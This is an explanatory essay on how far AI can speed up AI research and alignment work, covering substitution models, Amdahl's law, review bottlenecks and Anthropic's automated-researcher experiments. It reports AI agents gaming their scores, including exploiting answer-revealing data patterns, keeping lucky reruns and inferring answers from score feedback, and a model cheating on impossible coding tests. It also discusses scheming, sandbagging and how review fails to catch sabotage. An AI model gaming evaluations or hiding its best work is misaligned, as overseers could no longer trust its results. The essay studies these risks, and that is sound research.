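His equations also rule out σ = 0. If every unit of other work needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding would only free the half of the week that researchers used to spend on it. They could do twice as much other work, which would require twice as much code, not eight times as much. Kwa also considers 0.3 implausible, since researchers would have to be spending only 3.5 percent of their time on code. He concludes that σ is at least 0.5, which would mean that Amdahl's law underestimates the speedup from faster coding.

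This argument assumes that people write only as much code as is worth their time. Someone confident that σ is close to zero could instead conclude from the same data that most of the new code has little value for research.

Kwa tested one version of this possibility by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assuming that AI speeds up high-stakes code much less. For example, if low-stakes code used to take half of all coding time, the eightfold rise would imply that AI made it 23 times as fast and high-stakes code only 2.8 times as fast. Much of the extra code would then be low-stakes code, which is less valuable, and the uplift would be 2.5. Kwa considers low-stakes shares of 30 to 90 percent of coding time plausible, and across that range the uplift is between about 2.3 and 2.7.

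A more basic problem is that AI may use more lines of code for the same work. In METR's early 2025 experiment, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa calls the central estimate, 1.83, "sketchy". If it applied to Anthropic, code output would have risen only 4.4 times, and his range would fall to between 1.8 and 2.1. He doubts that longer code explains most of the rise. AI already wrote the majority of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier.

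People also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa says his colleagues at METR have redone a project's whole statistical analysis just for one sanity check. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a human four years. The fixes were evidently useful, but Anthropic describes them as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so they weren't worth four years of a researcher's time. Some people may also write more code because it has become more fun.

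Kwa's colleague Nate Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on a single measure. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. At σ = 1, the uplift would then be only 1.6, close to Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55 from a few months earlier. But Kwa also assumed that AI helps only with code. If it made other work 1.3 times as fast, his figure of 2.8 would rise to 3.2.

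Anthropic could resolve much of this by checking the length and usefulness of its new code. Until then, the eightfold rise supports a σ well above zero between coding and other research more strongly than it supports an uplift of 2.8. Even if half the new code were worthless, the remaining fourfold rise would be too large for σ = 0.

### The dispute over AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast much larger speedups than these. They estimate that getting from the superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence would take humans more than a century without AI help, but about a year with it. In their forecast, AI makes algorithmic progress 5 times as fast at the superhuman coder milestone and 2,000 times as fast at superintelligence.

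*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay from April 2025, objects that speedups this large are possible only if AI accelerates nearly every detail of the work. Besides experiments, AI development includes collecting data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. In the discussion below the essay, its author gives an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1 percent of the work. Suppose AI is vastly better than humans at 150 of them, moderately better at 40, and little or no help with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1 percent of the work, so the work as a whole can go at most 100 times as fast.

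Kokotajlo and Lifland anticipated the objection that tasks left to humans limit the total speedup. They imagine an AI that is far better than humans at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. Because carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to a factor of 2. But if the AI chooses experiments ten times as valuable, the company learns ten times as much from the same number. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat choosing experiments as a multiplier on all the other work, rather than as one task among many, as Amdahl's law does.

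That seems right, but it doesn't help much with the systems companies have now, which are better at coding than at choosing experiments. The essay makes a similar point, that good judgment about experiments will probably come well after skill at carrying them out.

For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore argue that a company would reorganize its work. Starting from their guess that coding would become about 100 times as fast, they estimate how much the company could gain from each of several changes:

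| Change | Effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|
| Concentrating computing power on the most important project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting less computing power on bugs and pointless runs | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots that all copies of the AI share | 0.8 to 1 times |

A company normally divides its machines between teams because a team that is busy writing code leaves its machines idle. If coding takes almost no time, one team can keep all the machines busy. Companies also often leave experiments running overnight unattended. With the extra labor of AI coders, they could avoid some of this waiting by watching every run and stopping it as soon as the answer was clear.

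Multiplying these guesses gives a speedup of 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland round down to 5. Under Amdahl's law, making coding 100 times as fast would give a speedup of 5 only if coding took up 81 percent of the original research time. If it took up half, the speedup would be just under 2, so most of their estimate depends on reorganizing the work.

Multiplying guesses in this way may give too high a number. When Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same method for the superhuman AI researcher, they got 417, which they thought was too high, and they settled on 25. They also cite a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The employees' direct estimates of how much faster progress would be with a large, fast AI workforce averaged about 5, but their estimates for the separate sources of speedup multiplied to about 14. If the 5.8 is too high by a factor similar to the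 survey's, the superhuman coder would speed up research only about twofold, close to what Amdahl's law gives.

Greenblatt replied to the essay that each milestone depends on the AI's weakest relevant skill. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher is at least as good as the best humans at every skill that would otherwise hold it back, so no research task remains for humans. It would also be 30 times as fast. Even if it were only as good as people at the ten difficult activities in the essay's example, it could finish them in a thirtieth of the time, which would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000.

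The essay's follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, accepted this and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, but suggested that such broadly defined milestones might take longer to reach. The author remained unsure how fast AI would improve at messy tasks that are hard to check, and whether it could find a way around every shortage of data, computing power and human expertise.

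The dispute is thus mostly about the period before full automation, when people still do some of the tasks. AI Futures now expects AI to speed up research less during that period. This change, made in its December 2025 model, is a large part of why its forecast for the full automation of coding moved back by about three to five years.

### Brilliant at some tasks or adequate at all of them

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks whether it is better for AI to become very good at a few research tasks or to take over many. The main inputs to his model are the share of tasks that machines do, how good they are at those tasks, and a bottleneck parameter θ, equal to (σ−1)/σ. In an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, Jones and a coauthor estimated that θ is about −1 in the median field, which corresponds to σ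 = 0.5. That estimate comes from differences between people rather than between tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

Jones also notes that his computer can do in a minute a large calculation in modern economics that would take him a lifetime by hand. Economics hasn't advanced anywhere near that much faster, so other tasks must be holding it back. This suggests that σ is well below 1, though it doesn't give an exact value.

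In his main example, machines of all kinds, from microscopes to computers, already do half the tasks in a field and account for a third of its research spending. The table shows how much faster the field could progress, for the same spending, if all its machines became infinitely good and AI also took over some of the human tasks, with θ at −1:

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speedup |
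|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25 percent | 4 |
| 50 percent | 9 |
| 90 percent | 225 |

The 225 is higher than the 100 in the table of ceilings because the machines researchers already use also improve, which multiplies the ceiling by 2.25. This is generous because it assumes AI can make those machines infinitely good, which it can't do for a particle accelerator. If AI can do only half of the existing machine tasks, the first row falls from 2.25 to 1.44.

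Research can't progress ten times as fast unless AI takes over at least 53 percent of the human tasks, no matter how capable the AI is. Automating more tasks than that greatly reduces how capable it has to be. If AI takes over 60 percent, machines must become about 100 times as productive as they are now, but at 80 percent, about 10 times is enough. So an AI that does most research tasks fairly well can be worth more than one that does a few of them perfectly.

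If machines took over every remaining task but were no better at the new tasks than at their current ones, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast.

Amdahl's law is the case where θ = −1 in Jones's description and σ = 0 in Tadepalli's model. The two differ in whether people move to other tasks. Suppose σ = 0.5 and AI becomes infinitely good at 90 percent of the tasks. If everyone stays on their original task, output rises tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. If people move to the remaining tasks, it rises 100-fold. A company that doesn't reassign its people could therefore lose most of the benefit of automation.

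### Why the last few percent matter so much

Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and 100,000 AI researchers, each as good as a human at the tasks it can do. Tadepalli's formula gives the number of human researchers who could do the same amount of work:

| Tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 50 percent | 200 | 400 |
| 90 percent | 1,000 | 9,300 |
| 99 percent | 10,000 | 93,000 |
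| All | 100,100 | 100,100 |

At σ = 0.5, automating the first 90 percent of tasks adds the equivalent of about 9,200 researchers, and automating the next 9 percent adds about 83,000. At σ = 0, automating the final 1 percent adds more than automating the other 99 percent.

Automating a task helps partly by freeing people to work on the tasks that remain. If AI takes over the first 9 percent of tasks, each remaining task gets only a tenth more human work. Going from 90 to 99 percent automation leaves people with a tenth as many tasks, so each remaining task gets ten times as much human work. This eases the shortage of human work that was limiting what all the AI labor could achieve.

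At σ = 0.5, an AI in this company is worth 0.3 percent of a human researcher at 50 percent automation, 9 percent at 90 percent automation and 92 percent at 99 percent automation. Its skill at each task it can do is the same in all three cases, so a test showing that an AI matches a human on one task isn't enough to determine which value applies.

Automating the last few percent of tasks matters much less when AI labor is scarce. If the company has 1,000 AI researchers instead of 100,000, then at 90 percent automation and σ = 0.5 it already has the equivalent of about 1,100 researchers, and automating the remaining tasks would add almost nothing. Tadepalli estimates that in AI development, the supply of AI labor is more likely than human tasks to limit a self-sustaining acceleration. In 80 percent of simulations, improvements in how efficiently AI can do its tasks were more limiting than the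 tasks left to humans.

That estimate depends on AI quickly taking over the tasks left to humans. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only humans can still do. The calculation assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. OpenAI's agents don't fit this pattern, since they fail at some very short tasks and complete others that take a human hours. If the tasks left to humans are difficult for reasons other than length, longer horizons may automate them much more slowly.

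It is also hard to tell how much of the work AI has taken over. Lines of code are a poor guide, because even if writing 80 percent of the code meant doing 80 percent of the coding, that would be only 40 percent of a job that is half coding. Anthropic has tried a more direct method: it divided its model development into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI has automated each one. It has published only the overall shares, so outsiders can't see which tasks remain.

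Near full automation, small errors in such a measurement greatly change the estimated ceiling on the speedup. If a company estimates that AI can do 98 percent of its research tasks, give or take one percentage point, the ceiling is between 33 and 100 times at σ = 0, and between about 1,100 and 10,000 times at σ = 0.5.

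## Which parts of alignment research hold back the rest

If the last few percent of tasks can decide how much a large AI workforce is worth, in alignment research those tasks will probably be the ones whose results are hardest to check. Developers can't easily train an AI to do work that nobody can grade, or safely rely on that work.

### Five kinds of work and how to check them

| Kind of work | Example | What people can check an AI's output against |
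|---|---|---|
| Experiments with a clear score | Training a chatbot to stop agreeing with users' mistakes | Tests that the AI never saw while it worked |
| Experiments with a disputed meaning | Testing a lie detector on today's models to learn whether it would work on more capable ones | Repeat experiments, which can confirm the result but not what it implies |
| Conceptual and theoretical work | Arguing that a way of supervising AI would still work if the AI were smarter than its supervisors | Proofs, if the claim is mathematical, and otherwise other people's arguments |
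| Forecasting how future systems could fail | Predicting that the next model will hide its mistakes | The next model, once it exists, and the record of past models |
| Reviewing others' results | Deciding whether a safety test is sound | Errors that someone planted on purpose, and questions that later work has settled |

Clear scores exist for more alignment work than one might expect. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, lists several. For example, an AI auditor can put a finished model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, while another AI judges what the model does. Researchers can also measure how well a weak supervisor trains a stronger model:

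> performance gap recovered = (strong model taught by the supervisor − supervisor) ÷ (strong model taught with correct answers − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60 percent of questions right. The strong model gets 90 percent right if it learns from correct answers, and 81 percent if it learns from the supervisor's answers. Learning from the supervisor has then recovered 70 percent of the gap between 60 and 90. But someone has to know the correct answers to calculate this, and the method is meant for questions where nobody does.

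Forecasts of how AI will fail are hard to check before it is too late to use them. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the failures of each generation of AI from what people knew about the previous one. But there have been few generations to train on, and a model that did well on all of them could still miss a new kind of failure.

### Carlsmith on empirical and conceptual research

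Carlsmith thinks trouble evaluating research could prevent people from automating it, even if the AI isn't working against them. Developers who can grade the work well can train an AI on the grades, or keep adjusting the system and see whether its work improves. Without good grading, the AI may learn to flatter its graders or cheat, or the graders may not know how to judge its work at all.

He divides research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, they mainly check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they also judge whether an experiment was well designed and which explanation fits the data. Scientists have a good record of settling such questions because they can run another experiment or check the mathematics. Conceptual researchers can do neither, at least not by the time they need an answer, so they have to rely on thinking and arguing. His examples of conceptual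 research include philosophy and futurism, where disagreements last much longer than in the empirical sciences.

This division depends on whether the work can be tested, not on how abstract it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. Research can become easier to check over time. Early arguments that AI might deceive its trainers were conceptual, but researchers can now test some of them on real models.

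Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is normal science, about as hard to evaluate as biology or physics. He worries more about the conceptual part, which includes working out how AI could become dangerous and building safety cases (arguments from many kinds of evidence that a system is safe enough to use).

He suggests automating the empirical work first and then using it to find better ways of checking the conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data and then test whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well themselves, can reproduce those results with the AI's help. Or they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which kinds of AI assistance help people find them.

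Researchers could also study how an AI's behavior carries over from easy tasks to harder ones. If training on easy problems makes it reliable on medium ones that people can still check, that is some evidence that it will be reliable on problems too hard for people to check. Interpretability might add evidence about whether the AI is trying to give a good answer.

The hard part is going from tasks with known answers to tasks without them. Carlsmith acknowledges that these experiments are harder to run in fields like philosophy, where people agree less about what is right. Leike's colleagues at Anthropic spent much of 2025 on supervising hard tasks without clear criteria and made little progress. But Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI researcher at the level of top human experts mainly through empirical work. If so, much of the conceptual work could wait until that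 AI can help.

### Errors that survive review

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps establish whether the next one is safe. At every step, someone has to combine the evidence into an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be convincing but disastrously wrong even if no AI tries to sabotage it.

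The argument concerns tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about a much more capable one. An AI that learns such a task from human feedback learns to give answers that convince people, whether or not they are correct. Later experiments would expose the errors in most fields, but in alignment people might discover an error only after they had released a dangerous model.

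Human researchers make errors of this kind too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. An AI may also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. Reviewers would also have far more to read and might be unable to follow some of the arguments.

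Combining evidence from many papers is difficult even if each paper is correct given its assumptions. Suppose a team thinks a model is as likely to be scheming as not. It then reads ten papers, each about a different test that a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent and the model passes them all, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. But suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all ten tests rely on the same false assumption, and that a scheming model would then pass every one. The probability that the model is scheming is then about 9 percent. A thousand more papers that rely on the same assumption would leave it at about 9 percent, however many researcher-years went into them.

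Leike is more hopeful. He points out that people will be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher does, since alignment research is their own field. If its taste is poor, they could let it try many things, pick out the interesting findings and have it replicate them many times. A reader of his essay objected that replication can't correct errors that models share. The reader added that judgment is part of every step of research, including choosing which results to plot, so people can't check it separately.

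Nobody has measured how many serious errors survive review in alignment research done by AI compared with research done by humans, so the size of this problem is unknown. Many of the errors that Bowkis and colleagues cite from current models are fairly easy to catch. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks. Their argument also applies much more to the final judgment that a powerful model is safe than to an experiment with a clear score.

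### Fifty times the output, twice the review

Human review can limit a team's progress even if the AI's work is as good as a person's. Suppose ten alignment researchers produce 20 results a week, and reviewers have time to examine all 20. AI then raises output 50-fold, to 1,000 results a week, while review capacity only doubles, to 40. If nobody uses a result before someone has reviewed it, then

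> useful output = number of results reviewed × their average value

If the reviewers choose 40 results at random, useful output merely doubles. The other 960 results help only by giving the reviewers more to choose from. Suppose the average result has a value of 1, values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an AI ranks all 1,000 so that people can review the top 40. With a perfect ranking, those 40 would average 2.15 standard deviations above the mean. With a less accurate ranking, that gain is multiplied by the correlation between the ranking and the true values.

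| Correlation between ranking and true value | Average value of the 40 | Useful output compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 times |
| 0.31 | 1.33 | 2.7 times |
| 0.75 | 1.81 | 3.6 times |
| 1 | 2.08 | 4.2 times |

The two middle correlations were calculated earlier for judges who pick the better of two proposals 60 and 77 percent of the time. The ten researchers now produce as much output as 500 would, but only as many usable results as 20 to 42 would.

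This team would gain much more from extra review than from extra research. With a correlation of 0.75, doubling review capacity again would raise useful output from 3.6 to 6.8 times the original level, while another 50-fold increase in results would raise it only to 4.6 times.

The limit is much looser for experiments with a clear score, because people don't have to read every result. Chen and colleagues' agents produced far more methods than people could have rerun to inspect, but a program scored each one, so people could focus on the best.

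Software companies already have more code than people can review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The share of code changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People didn't review any faster, so the company kept up by letting more changes through without human review. There was no sign of a sudden drop in quality, which is encouraging, but a wrong conclusion about the safety of future models might go unnoticed for longer than bad code, which often causes visible trouble within days.

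Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that automation affects both how much oversight AI R&D needs and how much people can provide. When AI does the coding, researchers have more time for review, and AI agents leave detailed logs that reviewers can inspect. But people who no longer do the hands-on work may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors, and a company that needs fewer researchers may have fewer people who can review the work.

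### Why trust affects the count

When people review a colleague's work, they usually have good reason to believe that the colleague was trying to get it right. Carlsmith gives the example of a manager whose code review would catch honest mistakes but not bugs an employee hid on purpose. That review is good enough if the manager has other reasons to trust the employee. Those reasons are weaker for an AI that might be misaligned, so its work needs a more thorough review.

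Checking a random sample of results is much better at catching careless errors than sabotage. Suppose a careless but honest researcher produces 100 results, five of them wrong. A reviewer who checks 20 at random has a 68 percent chance of finding at least one error and learning that the work needs a closer look. If a misaligned model has corrupted only the one result that matters most, the same check has a 20 percent chance of finding it.

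When review is the limit, the number of results a team can use is

> usable results per week = reviewer hours per week ÷ hours of checking per result

A team with 200 reviewer hours a week can use 200 results if each takes an hour to check, but only 40 if lack of trust raises that to five hours. A thousand AI researchers would then be worth a fifth as much as a thousand trusted ones with the same skill. Checking also can't recover work that a model never did. A scheming model might deliberately hold back its best research, called sandbagging, and everything it handed in could still pass review.

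The discount for lack of trust can shrink if alignment researchers find good evidence that a model isn't scheming. Reviewers can then spend less time on each of the model's results, so the same AI workforce is worth more human research.

### AI reviewers

AI may be able to do the reviewing too. Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that he was optimistic about automating alignment research partly because he thought evaluating it was easier than producing it, as with many other tasks. An AI reviewer could look for bugs, rerun the analysis and point people to the step most likely to be wrong. Two AIs could also debate whether a result is sound, with a person as the judge.

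An AI reviewer helps if it finds errors that the AI researcher missed, and if people can confirm those errors with less work than a full review. Suppose 100 results contain 20 serious errors, and the reviewer finds 80 percent of the errors it is able to recognize. If it can recognize all 20, it finds 16 and 4 remain. If 10 of the 20 come from a mistaken belief that the reviewer shares, it finds 8 of the other 10 and 12 remain.

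Some errors are easier for people to confirm than others. A person can simply look to see whether an AI reviewer is right that some test questions were also in the training data, but confirming its objection that an experiment has little to do with scheming takes nearly the same difficult judgment as before. Bowkis and colleagues make this point about methods that break a hard question into easier ones, some of which will still need judgment. They also note that existing methods of this kind don't solve the problem of combining evidence that shares assumptions. By Amdahl's law, if a person still has to do a tenth of each review, AI can raise review capacity at most tenfold.

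Little evidence so far suggests that AI review relieves human reviewers. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of code than those who didn't. This might be because the teams with the longest backlogs adopted it first. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more direct test for alignment, in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

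### Comparison with capabilities research

Capabilities researchers also need judgment, and AI can flatter or cheat them too. The main argument that alignment is harder to automate concerns feedback. Griffin (2026) observes in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that the answer to a vague question in capabilities research, such as whether an idea is good, eventually shows up in benchmark scores or profit. Nobody can safely run the corresponding test for alignment, which would mean releasing a possibly misaligned superintelligence to see what happens. Alignment researchers have to use indirect measures instead, which can be misleading if a model hides its misbehavior.

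The two fields also have to prove different things. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts showing what a system can do with showing what nobody can make it do. A few successes are enough to demonstrate an ability. To demonstrate that a failure is rare takes many trials. If a model behaves well in n independent trials, one can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about

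> 3 ÷ n

Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to situations like those in the trials, and people who want to misuse the model will look for situations the trials didn't cover.

Much alignment research is short of staff and needs little computing power. Carlsmith notes that its experiments often use far less than those in capabilities research, so extra labor is less likely to be stuck waiting for machines. In Chen and colleagues' work, the agents' half-hour training runs each needed only one chip. Leike adds that his colleagues spend only a very small part of their research time on decisions that require taste, so automating the engineering would let them do much more even if they still made all those decisions. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn says he thinks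 AI can already automate processes designed by people for many kinds of safety work, but he is much more skeptical about automating research itself.

Experiments that now take little computing power may need more later. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when an AI has worked on a task for days, and researchers might need many such runs to study them. Carlsmith adds that if the initial training of large models produced schemers, researchers might have to repeat that training in different ways, which would take a lot of computing power.

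Alignment problems could also slow capabilities research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that developers can't make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems for automated research. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to solve some of these problems. But a company can retry a failed training run, so for capabilities work it could accept an AI researcher that is too unreliable to judge whether a powerful model is safe.

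Experiments with a clear score are probably at least as easy to automate in alignment as in capabilities research. But the final judgment about safety is probably harder to automate than anything capabilities researchers need, and more experiments can replace only part of it. Comparing the average speeds of the two fields would hide this difference. The important question, as Griffin points out, is whether people solve alignment for a given level of AI before AI reaches that level.

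Some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen during a critical period of 6 to 12 months, once AI is capable enough to do it. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, disputes this, arguing that useful automated research depends mainly on what institutions can do, which more intelligent AI doesn't provide by itself. For example, a company could start a thousand AI researchers in a day, but training people to review their results would take much longer, so the training would have to begin before the critical period.

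## What experiments with automated alignment researchers measured

Anthropic has run two experiments in which AI agents and human researchers worked on the same alignment problems, all with clear scores. In one, the agents scored 0.97 and the humans 0.23. In the other, the agents closed 85 percent of a safety gap and the humans 20 percent. The humans and the agents were doing quite different work, so these results don't measure how many researchers an agent is worth.

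### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The earlier experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), gave nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 a small version of a problem that people will face if AI becomes smarter than they are. A weak model labels training examples, with many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The agents had to find a training method that would make the strong model much better than the weak one.

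The score was the performance gap recovered, which runs from 0 (the strong model does no better than its teacher) to 1 (it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels). EleutherAI, an AI research group, notes that a strong model that imitated its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, would score 0. A good method therefore has to keep the strong model from learning the teacher's mistakes.

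The experiment went as follows:

1. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, and their best score was 0.23.
2. Each agent got its own workspace, the humans' code for those methods and a different starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight.
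3. The agents thought of methods, ran experiments and sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a score. Their workspaces didn't contain the correct answers.
4. They shared findings and code with each other and decided for themselves what to try next.

The agents worked for a combined 800 hours over five days, and their best method scored 0.97. Running the agents and training the models cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The strong model had only four billion parameters, so each training run took less than two hours and the agents could try many ideas.

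### What people contributed

The 800 hours don't include the work people did to make the problem suitable for agents. People chose the problem and the score, assembled the data and tried to remove patterns that would give away the answers. Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), acknowledges that the company deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation and that most alignment problems are much less neat. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that even if AI fully automated work on problems of this kind, people would still have to decide which scores are worth raising.

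Agents might not make such decisions the way people do. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) tested this with 152 prominent machine-learning papers. Agents were given background similar to what each paper's human authors had, but they frequently failed to arrive at the authors' key decisions. A different decision can be just as good, though, so this doesn't show that agents would choose worse problems.

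Although vague, the starting directions seem to have mattered a lot. A second team of nine agents worked without them, soon settled on similar ideas and finished with a score a little below 0.7, just under three times the human score. The directions presumably took people very little time to write, so a small amount of human labor may account for almost 0.3 of the first team's final score of 0.97. But Wen and colleagues ran only one team with directions and one without, so luck could explain some of the difference.

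Agents did worse with more detailed guidance. They did badly when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they couldn't test a doubtful assumption with a small experiment before training a model. They also did badly when they started from a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written, many of which sounded good but didn't work.

Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments might make up for weak research taste. That is plausible for this problem, since the score shows which idea worked best.

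### How well the 0.97 held up

The agents also tried to game the score. Some found patterns in the data that revealed the right answers without help from the teacher. Others retrained a method many times and kept the luckiest result, or worked out answers from changes in the score. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, but the agents could still ask for a score as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods to the test data. The 0.97 is therefore probably higher than the same method would score on fresh data.

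Results on other tasks are a better guide. Wen and colleagues took two of the agents' best methods, retuned their settings and applied them to judging math and code. The best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, and its code score was still about twice that of the best human-tuned method. The other scored 0.75 on math but made the strong model worse on code.

Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the paper it had scored 0.78, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that their setup was at fault, because they tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences. But they also think the agents' ideas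 tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents used to develop them.

### Fixes for ten alignment failures

The August 2026 study used a newer model and more realistic problems. Chen and colleagues set teams of five agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, to work on ten alignment failures, one at a time. Each team had up to 48 hours to improve an open model with between 2 and 7 billion parameters. It worked toward three to five benchmarks per failure, and its result on each was

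> share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third scores 43 percent, and one that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero.

The agents found ways to reduce all ten failures. They closed 26 percent of the gap for sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistakes), the smallest share, and 96 percent for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), the largest. For all ten, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also had another AI invent new scenarios to provoke each kind of misbehavior, and the improved models did better in almost all of these audits.

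People's choice of benchmarks again mattered. One team worked toward a single benchmark for prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). Its best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark, but closed only 2 percent on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 12 percent on a third. Three other teams, each working on jailbreaks with a single benchmark, also found methods that on average produced no improvement on benchmarks the teams hadn't seen.

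High scores didn't always mean better behavior, either. In the deception audit, where lower is better, the original model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. The difference between the two methods is within the margin of error. On prompt injection, the winner was only slightly better than the mid-ranked method. Much of the agents' later work may therefore have improved the benchmark scores without making the models much safer.

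The fixes may also have reduced capabilities. Anthropic announced that they worked without doing so, but the check could catch only large drops. Scores on an instruction-following test fell after the fixes for all ten failures, and for five of them the drop was about 10 to 12 points. In another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues describe capability as "largely" preserved, which fits these figures better.

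A monitoring model found that agents still tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result.

### Twenty-eight researchers and a web form

The humans in this study did a much more limited job than the agents. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people through Surge AI, a company that supplies expert workers, and paid them $150 an hour. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures.

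Each person had up to eight hours per idea to fill in a web form describing a training method, including its objective and data. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. A second expert reviewed every proposal. Chen and colleagues then implemented each method and trained the model with it three times. The people who proposed the methods ran no experiments and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score.

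This produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The table shows the best human idea that passed the capability check, next to the agents' best method:

| Alignment failure | Gap closed by agents | Gap closed by best human idea | Hours until the agents were ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96 percent | 0 | 0 |
| Deception | 82 percent | 51 percent | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | 79 percent | 2 percent | 2.8 |
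| Jailbreaks | 67 percent | 10 percent | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60 percent | 0 | 6.7 |
| Power seeking | 41 percent | 0 | 3.5 |
| Sycophancy | 26 percent | 12 percent | 7.4 |

The only human idea for power seeking closed 23 percent of the gap but failed the capability check. Its author could quite possibly have fixed the problem with one round of feedback. The agents took 3.5 hours to pass 23 percent.

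The widely quoted comparison of 85 percent with 20 percent is about deception. Anthropic got the 85 by averaging the results of the agents' best method across several runs, and the 20 by averaging the results of six people's proposals, good and bad. The best human proposal that passed the check closed 51 percent, and another closed 68 percent but failed it. The agents therefore did 4.3, 1.6 or 1.2 times as well as the humans on deception, depending on which human result one uses. Anthropic's statement that Claude's best method was 20 percent better than the best human proposal matches the comparison of 82 percent with 68 percent.

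The agents also had far more attempts. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, as assumed earlier, the best of 150 independent attempts is about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of six is about 1.3. The agents' attempts were far from independent (98 percent of their methods for sycophancy used the same published technique), but the agents could still have won without having better ideas on average. Chen and colleagues say their results aren't a direct comparison because the agents had more attempts and the humans couldn't revise their work. They also say researchers at leading companies might have done better.

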